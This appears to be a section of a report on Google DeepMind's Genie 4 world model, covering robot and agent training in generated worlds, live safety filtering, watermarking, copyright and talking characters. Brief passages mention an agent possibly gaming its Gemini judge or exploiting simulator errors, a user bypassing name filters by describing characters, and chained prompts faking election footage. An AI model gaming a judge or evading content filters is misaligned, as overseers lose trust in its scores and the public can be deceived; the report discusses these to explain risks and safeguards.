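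Artists have a further objection, which better technology won't remove. Much of a game's character comes from early sketches, and an artist who draws six bad monasteries may discover what the seventh should be. A team that starts from a finished-looking generated world may settle on the first attractive version. A greybox doesn't carry this risk because it is so plain. But a team that can try ten settings in an hour may also be more willing to abandon a weak one. No published study has compared starting from sketches with starting from worlds generated by Genie 4.

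Temporary material can also end up in the finished game. Sandfall Interactive released Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 in 2025 with some AI-generated placeholder textures still in it, and replaced them within days. The Indie Game Awards still withdrew the two prizes it had given the game that December. Genie 4 makes this accident less likely because a session produces no textures or models that a team could leave in the game. The risk returns if the team feeds a saved frame into Marble and builds on the result.

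## Can Genie 4's worlds train and test robots and other AI agents?

A robot learning to clear a table will break a lot of glasses. In a generated kitchen the glasses cost nothing, and the robot's trainers can request events that might take months to happen in a real one, such as a cat jumping onto the table. They hope the robot can then apply what it learned in a real kitchen. Google DeepMind had this in mind in December 2024, when it said Genie 2 could give future agents a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds".

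So far Google has shown one robotics experiment with Genie 4 and published no measurements from it. Better evidence comes from Genie 3, Veo and other labs' models.

Much of that evidence is about testing, which is easier than training. Training changes the agent, so errors in the simulation can end up in its behaviour. Testing only measures how often a finished agent succeeds, so a simulator that makes every task a little too hard can still show which of two robots is better.

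### What the method needs

Roboticists call the program that controls a robot its policy. *GigaWorld-1*, a July 2026 paper on judging policies with world models, *GigaWorld-1* (2026), describes a loop that runs roughly like this:

```
action       = policy(picture, robot's state, instruction)
next picture = world model(earlier pictures, action)
```

The policy then receives the new picture and chooses again. This loop is useful only if the physics is right wherever the task depends on it. A robot walking down a corridor mostly needs the walls to stay in place, while one lifting a wine glass needs the simulated glass to slip against its rubber grip as much as a real glass would.

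The picture also has to respond correctly to each action, and the Genie 4 API is poorly suited to robot arms. The policies in Google's Veo study, described below, issue 50 commands a second to a pair of arms. Genie 4 accepts key presses and typed sentences, so a program has no direct way to tell it to turn a wrist by four degrees. R&D World reported that Google listed a constrained set of actions among Genie 3's limits too. Genie 4 also keeps generating while the agent chooses its next action, whereas a research simulator can wait.

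Someone also has to judge from Genie 4's video whether the attempt succeeded. Training usually takes a very large number of attempts, which is expensive at ten cents a second.

### Google's robotics experiment

Google DeepMind says on its Genie 4 page that the experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon guides Genie 4 with captions "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

The experiment shows that Genie 4 can draw a robot carrying out a plan, and that another model can direct the robot as the video runs. But as in Leiphone's checkers example, Genie 4 may still draw the robot picking up a piece that a real one would miss. A real robot's motors receive commands to turn each joint by some amount, and whether the robot lifts the piece depends on its aim, its grip and the piece's weight. To test a policy, a simulator has to start from those commands and predict the result, including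 when the gripper misses.

Google's software for real robots similarly separates planning from movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that arranges the steps of a task and calls on separate control software to move the robot. That software can be a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the Genie 4 experiment, Argon does the planning, and Genie 4 replaces both the control software and the physical world. The experiment could therefore test a plan at most, and even that is doubtful. If the plan had the robot fill a bottle before taking off the cap, Genie 4 might well show the water going in.

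*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published two weeks before Google announced Genie 4, describes a similar exercise. Argon steered a pair of robot hands in a video generated by Gemini Omni until five Scrabble tiles spelled "ARGON". Over 33 steps, it wrote timestamped instructions, inspected the resulting frames and revised the instructions. Google prompted Argon to state which parts of the table become empty after an object moves, which suggests that Omni sometimes drew a tile in its new position and left a copy in the old one. This error can't happen on a real table.

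In the same post, Argon used a conventional simulator to practise for a task on a real robot. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, had to step on the pedal of a bin and drop a drinks can inside. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics engine that explicitly calculates forces and contacts, and rehearsed balancing on three legs before trying the real pedal. Balance depends on forces, which Genie 4 has to infer from pictures, though one example isn't enough to settle which kind of simulator is better.

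### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, built on Gemini, that plays video games. It sees the screen as a player would and responds with key presses and mouse movements, so it suits Genie's controls much better than a robot arm does.

*SIMA 2* (2025) tested its agent in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent had learned to act only in games and research environments, but it could navigate to particular places in these worlds. The paper presents this as a qualitative test, with examples but no success rate.

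A later experiment in the paper is closer to what Google wants from Genie 4, because the agent also trained in the generated worlds. SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes and took its final test in natural landscapes. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. A Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in the natural landscapes, where the agent might have to reach a red mushroom.

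This result is more convincing because the scenery changed between practice and testing, and memorising a sweet shop would not help SIMA 2 find a mushroom. However, Genie 3 generated both the practice worlds and the test worlds, so an error common to both would not show up. SIMA 2 might also have learned to get higher scores from the Gemini judge without getting better at the tasks.

Results from ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to SIMA 2, provide some evidence against that last possibility. After the team used the same method there, the agent progressed much further through the game's technology tree and built a shelter within an hour. Whether the agent has built a shelter doesn't depend on the score a judge gives the video, so this supports the scoring method. But ASKA is an ordinary coded game, so the result isn't evidence about whether Genie 3's worlds are accurate.

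Genie 3 was not given SIMA's goal and responded only to the agent's actions, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. This was one advantage over the set-up with captions, because no caption could prompt Genie 3 to show SIMA 2 reaching the mushroom if the agent had walked away from it.

No physical robot took part, and reaching a mushroom requires little of the simulated physics beyond solid ground. SIMA's developers suggest that such skills may eventually transfer to the physical world. A developer with a keyboard-based agent could already try something similar through the API, if the agent can handle the delay.

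### Waymo's driving simulator

Google's sister company Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, uses a simulator built on Genie 3 called the Waymo World Model, introduced in February (Waymo, 2026). One simulation starts with a real event and then switches to generated images as Waymo's driving software avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way.

Simulators that replay recorded drives have trouble with such events because few recordings exist. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the new model lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". The Genie researchers gave heise online the examples of an elephant on the road and a tornado. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo wants its driving software to train on rare cases like these.

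Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving and made it produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's cars rely on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The Genie 4 API does not provide lidar data, so Waymo's simulator shows what a company can build from the technology with much deeper access to the model than API customers have.

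Simulations of rare events are also the hardest to check. Engineers can compare a simulated traffic jam with thousands of recorded ones, but they have very little footage of cars meeting elephants. If the simulated elephant moves out of the way too easily, the driving software may learn to leave too little room. Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI", so it doesn't have to rely on simulator results alone to show that a car is safe.

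### Robot arms in a Veo simulator

Google's most careful comparison of generated and real results used its video generator Veo 2. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team trained Veo further on recordings of robots. Given an image of the scene and a sequence of robot poses, the adapted model predicted the views from four cameras. Unlike the caption experiment, this required the model to predict the effects of the robot's movements.

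The team compared eight policies for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. They ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the simulator and on the real robot. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the policies achieved in real trials.

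The team then used an image model to edit the opening picture, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt each scene on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but this figure is imprecise because it comes from only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a familiar banana instead.

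The safety tests are the best argument for this kind of simulation. In one edited scene, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

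A danger found this way is useful even if the simulator is often wrong, because engineers can check it on hardware. A test that finds no danger is much less informative, because the policy may be safe or the video model may have failed to generate the accident. The Veo simulator made serious mistakes, especially when the robot touched small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

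Genie 4 can run much longer than eight seconds, but its public interface provides only one view. The Gemini Robotics Team described generating consistent views from several cameras for a minute or more as a goal not yet reached.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Several 2026 papers examine this question for other learned simulators, and their results mostly support using them to rank policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in generated video, used GPT-4o to judge the results, and found a correlation of 0.989 with the policies' positions on RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. Its simulator received the opening image and each policy's action sequence, so the test measured how well the simulator predicted the consequences of those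 actions, and the policies never had to react to a generated frame.

Even correlations this high don't mean that the simulated success rates match the real ones. Suppose three robots succeed 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time in reality, and a simulator gives them 40, 30 and 20 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is half the real rate. An engineer could use those scores to choose the best robot, but not to predict how often it would fail.

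Researchers therefore also measure how large the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, take the largest difference in real success rate, and average these differences over all the policies. If two policies succeed 80 and 70 percent of the time in reality and the simulator reverses their order, the result is 0.10. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.002, which means the simulator made almost no ranking mistakes that matter.

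Simulated scores can be too low or too high. The Veo simulator's scores were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks but slightly higher scores in simulation than on hardware. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its two learned simulators tended to make tasks easier, though that comparison had only five real attempts for each policy and task. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) reports high correlation on three tasks, including folding cloth, but tested only 20 starting arrangements for each, enough for only a rough estimate of each success rate.

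The quality of the world model makes a large difference. *BWM* (2026) lists six world models used to evaluate the same five policies. Their correlations with a conventional simulator ranged from 0.483 to 0.986. *PrimeSim* (2026) also used a conventional simulator as its reference. The paper's own model was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, while an adapted version of the public video model Wan2.2 underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Developers would notice such errors when choosing between two good versions of a robot, which is when they most need the world model.

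Good results from one learned simulator therefore don't remove the need to test another. Genie 4 would first need a way to accept robots' movements as input, and then its own comparison with real robots.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The main objection to training in generated worlds is that an agent may learn to exploit their errors. Suppose a simulated cup sticks to a robot's hand whenever the fingers come within a centimetre of it. Training would then reward a quick, imprecise grasp. The robot's score would keep rising with practice in the simulation, but the grasp would fail on a real cup.

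This could be a serious problem for the training method in *Physical Canvas* (2026). A policy starts from a real scene and tries several courses of action in a world model that predicts touch as well as vision. A reward model scores the outcomes, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that scored better. Both the world model and the reward model stay fixed, so if either has an error that the policy can exploit, training won't correct it. Predicting touch should at least make the sticky cup easier to detect.

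Supporters of generated worlds often point to their variety, which helps against random errors, such as a table that is slightly the wrong height, but not against errors that appear in every kitchen. A tendency to show success is probably one of these shared errors, because people mostly record robots doing things correctly. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* addresses this more directly by modeling how attempts fail as well as how they succeed.

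Conventional simulators make errors too. They have trouble with liquids and soft objects, and the Gemini Robotics Team says it can take experts months to make a simulator's images resemble a real camera's. A learned simulator that handles cloth reasonably well may be more useful than a physics engine that handles it badly, even if the physics engine handles wooden blocks better.

The safest approach is to use generated worlds to narrow the choices and real hardware to confirm them. A team could test 50 versions of a policy in simulation and put the best three on a robot. The Gemini Robotics Team recommends a similar combination for safety: many simulated tests and a few careful real ones. This limits the damage from simulator errors because the real tests catch policies that only do well in simulation. Developers still have to pay for a real robot.

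For Genie 4 today, the objection is strongest for tasks that involve touching things, where small errors in force or position change the result. It is weaker for navigation, where SIMA 2's results give some reason for optimism.

### What practice would cost

At the API price, 1,000 hours of experience in Genie 4 would cost about $363,000. A Tier 3 account can run 1,000 two-minute sessions a day, or about 33 hours, so collecting 1,000 hours would take a month.

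Testing is much cheaper. Running eight policies on the Veo study's 80 scenes would take 640 eight-second runs, or about 85 minutes of video. That much Genie 4 output costs $516 and fits within one day's Tier 3 allowance, although the API can't currently accept the robot's movements. *RoboWorld* used 100 chip-hours on H100s to evaluate its eight policies, including the computing for the policies themselves, which would cost $500 at $5 per chip-hour.

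Training can take far more attempts. A million eight-second attempts would cost about $806,000 and, at one attempt per session, take 1,000 days. Fitting 15 attempts into each two-minute session would cut that to 67 days, but Genie 4 has no command that restores the opening scene exactly. If the robot knocks the cup onto the floor in the first attempt, the cup is still there for the second, unless a typed instruction puts it back or the model fails to keep its position consistent.

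Google's researchers don't have to pay the public price for sessions, but outsiders could more realistically start with an open model. At the same rental price, 1,000 hours of Skywork's Matrix-Game 2.0 would cost about $5,000, though its controls also suit agents like SIMA better than robot arms.

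## What safeguards apply, and what could go wrong?

A generated world that looks realistic but behaves wrongly can mislead people as well as robots. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 combines real-time generation with photorealism, and that it wants to release this combination responsibly. Google's video generators already make clips that look filmed, but Genie 4 generates the scene while someone is steering it, which leaves Google much less opportunity to check the output.

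### Checking a scene while someone is watching it

Genie 4 generates each session as the user watches, so Google cannot review the whole session before showing it. With Veo, Google can check the request, generate the clip, examine every frame and the soundtrack, and withhold the clip if anything is wrong.

The opening description and reference image are the easiest to check, because the user hasn't seen anything yet. Typed instructions also leave some time for a check, since their effects take a second or two to appear. But a series of individually harmless instructions can produce fake footage of an attack on an election. For example, a user could start with a quiet street and a polling station, then ask for smoke, people running, and the camera shake of a phone video. A filter has to check the whole session to catch this.

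Key presses are even harder to filter because they have no content to check. If a user turns around on a crowded beach, the model has to generate the people behind them, and nobody knows what the frame will show until it exists.

If a program that checks the frames themselves needs 300 milliseconds, about seven frames reach the screen before it finishes. Google could hold back every frame until the check is done, but a key press would then take 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to show instead of 0.2 to 0.5. Speech is harder to check, because a sentence may be harmless until its last word.

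False alarms also matter more in a live session. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects one frame in 100,000. A two-minute session has 2,880 frames, so if the errors were independent, the filter would interrupt about one innocent session in 35. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice the errors would probably cluster in fewer sessions.)

Google DeepMind's page mentions "strict safety guardrails" consistent with its policies for other models, but doesn't explain how they work during a session. Gemini already checks the frames to see whether requested events have happened, so Google could also use it to check for prohibited content. Developers should plan for sessions that stop partway through, and find out whether Google charges for them.

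### What Google has tested

Google DeepMind says that before the October preview, it gave Genie 4 to trusted testers for early feedback and ran rigorous internal safety evaluations to prevent harmful or malicious content. It gives no results from either step. The evaluations came before the API release, so they may not cover apps in which an outside program writes the instructions.

The company's documents for other models give some idea of what such evaluations involve. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes tests of an image generator for violence, hate and sexual content. Specialised teams, separate from the developers, also tested for child safety and how the model represents people. Other staff tried to provoke bad output (red teaming), and an internal council reviews models before launch.

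Even that card gives developers little to work with. It reports that Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3 in Google's own tests, but developers can't judge that result unless they know how Imagen 3 did.

A model card is a short document about a model's limitations and the steps taken to reduce its risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a member of the model family on which Google partly built Genie 4, but that model makes finished clips, so its card can't address the risks specific to live generation. Developers using Genie 4 would want to know how often harmful content gets through after several edits, how quickly the stream stops when it does, and how often the filters block harmless content. Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 gives none of these figures.

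### How SynthID marks a world

Every video and soundtrack from Genie 4 contains SynthID, Google's imperceptible watermark. Someone with the right detector can later identify the output as made by a Google model, but the watermark doesn't restrict what people can make.

To watermark images, Google DeepMind trained two neural networks together. One makes tiny pixel changes across the picture, and the other learns to detect them. Engineers can train such a pair to cope with damage by compressing or cropping the marked picture before passing it to the second network. For video, Google marks each frame. This suits Genie 4 because the first network could mark a frame without access to later ones, though Google hasn't described the version it uses for Genie 4.

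According to Google, the system watermarks audio by first converting the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It then adds the watermark to that picture and converts the picture back into sound.

A watermark in the pixels has an advantage over a label in the file's metadata, which social networks often remove when someone uploads a video. Google says its image watermark survives filters, colour changes and ordinary compression, and its audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their own company's system and found that a version for outside partners beat other published methods on both picture quality and resistance to common edits.

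*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents a tool for deliberately removing watermarks. It disrupts the frequency patterns that carry them and needs no access to the detector. IEEE Spectrum reported that it removed 79 percent of SynthID marks in the researchers' tests, a figure that Google disputed. Those tests used still images. One minute of Genie 4 output has 1,440 frames, and a forger would have to remove the watermark from nearly all of them without making the picture flicker.

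Filming the screen with a phone is much easier. The phone records the picture at an angle, adds ripple patterns where its pixels and the screen's don't line up, and may blend two frames into one. A watermark that survives compression may not survive these changes, and Google DeepMind's page gives no detection rates for Genie 4 under any kind of editing.

The viewer also has to think of checking. In December 2025 Google let people upload videos of up to 90 seconds to its Gemini app to look for SynthID. If that limit still applies, someone with a full two-minute Genie 4 recording would have to shorten it first. A positive result is good evidence that a Google model was involved, but a negative result means very little, because the video could come from another company's model or a forger could have removed the mark.

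### The rules developers agree to

Google's general terms for the Gemini API require developers to follow its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The December 2024 version bans child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who haven't consented, and impersonation meant to deceive, among other things. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. The same polling-station scene could therefore be legitimate in a feature film and prohibited on a fake news account, and no filter could distinguish the two uses from the frames alone.

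According to Google's help page from before the Genie 4 release, Project Genie takes extra precautions for minors and for uploaded photos of people. Users can also flag an offensive clip, report a legal problem and delete their data. Developers can't assume the API includes these safeguards. An app that lets users upload photos needs its own button for reporting abuse and someone to read the reports.

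Google's reference for the general Interactions API lists a field for safety settings. With Gemini's text models, developers have used such settings to make filters stricter or looser for categories such as harassment, but could not change Google's core protections for children. A developer can find out whether Genie 4 accepts these settings by running one short session.

Google's API terms have said that Google does not claim ownership of what users generate, and that it may generate the same or similar content for others. This doesn't necessarily give the developer full ownership of a generated world. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and it's uncertain how much of a Genie 4 session a user has authored by writing two sentences and exploring the world. A studio would have a stronger claim to a world if an artist had drawn it first.

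The general Gemini API stores exchanges by default and keeps them for 55 days on paid accounts, according to Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Interactions API Skill*, a third-party copy of Google's notes. Developers can opt out with `store=false`, but this also disables background work. If Genie 4 follows the same rules, an architect sending confidential pictures of an unpublished design might want to opt out. They would then need to check that `cancel()` still works, because in the general API it applies to background exchanges.

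### Fabricated footage and real people

Coverage of Genie 4 so far hasn't reported anyone using it to deceive the public. But the API accepts a reference image, so a user could try to misuse it by starting a world from a photograph of a politician or a former partner.

Genie 4 is more useful for faking several views of the same event than for faking a single clip. For a single clip, Omni Flash offers higher resolution, and a forger can rerun it until the result is convincing. But two Genie 4 sessions started from the same picture could imitate footage from two witnesses on different sides of a street, and people tend to trust an event more when two witnesses seem to have filmed it. The model's poor memory gives some protection if somebody compares the clips, because the shops and bystanders probably won't match.

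Impersonating someone on a video call would be difficult at present, because the impostor would have to type each line and wait for the character to say it.

A less obvious problem has already occurred with Genie 3, whose walkable version of Dorothea Lange's photograph blended real and invented scenery. Starling Lab compares this with SHARP, an Apple model that also lets a viewer move around inside a photograph. SHARP's illusion breaks as soon as the viewer steps well outside the original picture, which at least shows where the evidence ends. Nobody meant the Lange scene to deceive, so a policy against deception wouldn't have stopped it. A museum could reduce the risk by keeping the original photograph on screen and telling visitors that the rest is invented.

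### Copied characters and games

Copyright is the best-documented problem, although the evidence concerns Project Genie with Genie 3. *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, an article by Jay Peters of The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox, describes how Peters made playable imitations of Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild in January 2026. To Peters's surprise, the Zelda character opened a paraglider when he jumped. Peters suspected that the model had learned this from gameplay videos.

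Peters had less success with Kingdom Hearts, a series that includes Disney characters. Project Genie refused a prompt that named some of them. When he described the characters without naming them, the app drew a preview picture of close lookalikes but then refused to generate the world. So there seem to have been at least two checks, one that caught the names and a later one that caught the lookalikes. An API developer who wants a similar safeguard could generate a still picture and check it before sending it to Genie 4.

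Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, responded to Peters for Google. He called Project Genie an experimental prototype designed to follow users' prompts, and said Google was monitoring it and listening to feedback. Shortly before Peters published, the app stopped making worlds based on Super Mario 64. The stated reason was the "interests of third-party content providers".

ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that rights holders were getting some users' clips removed from social media, where imitations of Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog were circulating. It also says the app appeared to have no specific guardrails for copyrighted material. The app did have some, as Peters's experience shows, but they were uneven.

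The safeguards could also be too strict. aggregoctt's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes a tester who couldn't make anything close to nudity or Disney's work. The app also refused mermaids in underwater fantasy lands and ice queens in wintry castles, though both are much older than Disney's films about them. A children's author with an original mermaid might well be refused too.

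Disney's special treatment may stem from a cease-and-desist letter it sent Google in December 2025, the month before Project Genie opened. According to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*, Disney accused Google of refusing to use available technology to prevent infringement and demanded to know which of its works Google had trained on. The letter covered models such as Veo and Nano Banana. HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* reports that Google removed the videos Disney had flagged and pointed to the controls it offers copyright holders. One is Google-Extended, which lets websites opt out of AI training. The other, Content ID, finds copies on YouTube, but a newly generated Mario may not match any existing footage.

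The dispute over training data is separate from the one over output. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) asserts that Google trained the model on YouTube footage, mostly without permission. Rivas said only that Genie 3 learned primarily from "publicly available data from the web". Public availability doesn't settle whether a company may train on a video.

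A company may block a request just to avoid an argument, so Kotaku went too far in concluding that Project Genie's blocks showed the Nintendo imitations were illegal. Courts are still working out who is responsible when a user asks an AI model for a famous character. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the image generator company Midjourney wants to narrow a suit against it by relying on a Supreme Court ruling that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

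A developer who advertises an app with a picture of Mario would be in a weak position under the studios' argument. The developer would have a better case if Mario appeared only because users occasionally typed his name, especially if the app tried to stop them.

None of these tests used Genie 4. Google may have improved the filters since January, and those Peters encountered may be part of Project Genie rather than the underlying model. A developer could repeat his prompts through the API for a few dollars, but doing so may break the rules.

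### Characters that talk

Google DeepMind says that Genie 4's characters "can speak directly with you". The launch coverage reports no harm from this, so evidence of possible harm has to come from chatbots.

A character could say something false. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A property company whose generated estate agent falsely promises a second parking space could face a similar claim.

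Genie 4 makes such mistakes harder to catch. With a text chatbot, the developer's program can check a reply before showing it. Genie 4 delivers speech as audio, so the program would have to delay the video while it transcribes the speech. Where exact wording matters, as with prices or medical advice, it is safer to display text over the video and limit the character's speech to small talk.

The other risk is attachment. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

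Research on attachment is less clear than the lawsuits suggest. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Heavy users were lonelier in every group, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

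Genie 4 adds a face and a place to the voice, which could strengthen the effect, though the two-minute limit and the price work strongly against it. Characters also can't remember earlier sessions, but a developer could save a summary of each conversation and include it in the next opening description, with a picture of the same character. If Google lengthens sessions and lowers the price, as developers would like, it will also remove most of what now makes a Genie 4 companion impractical.
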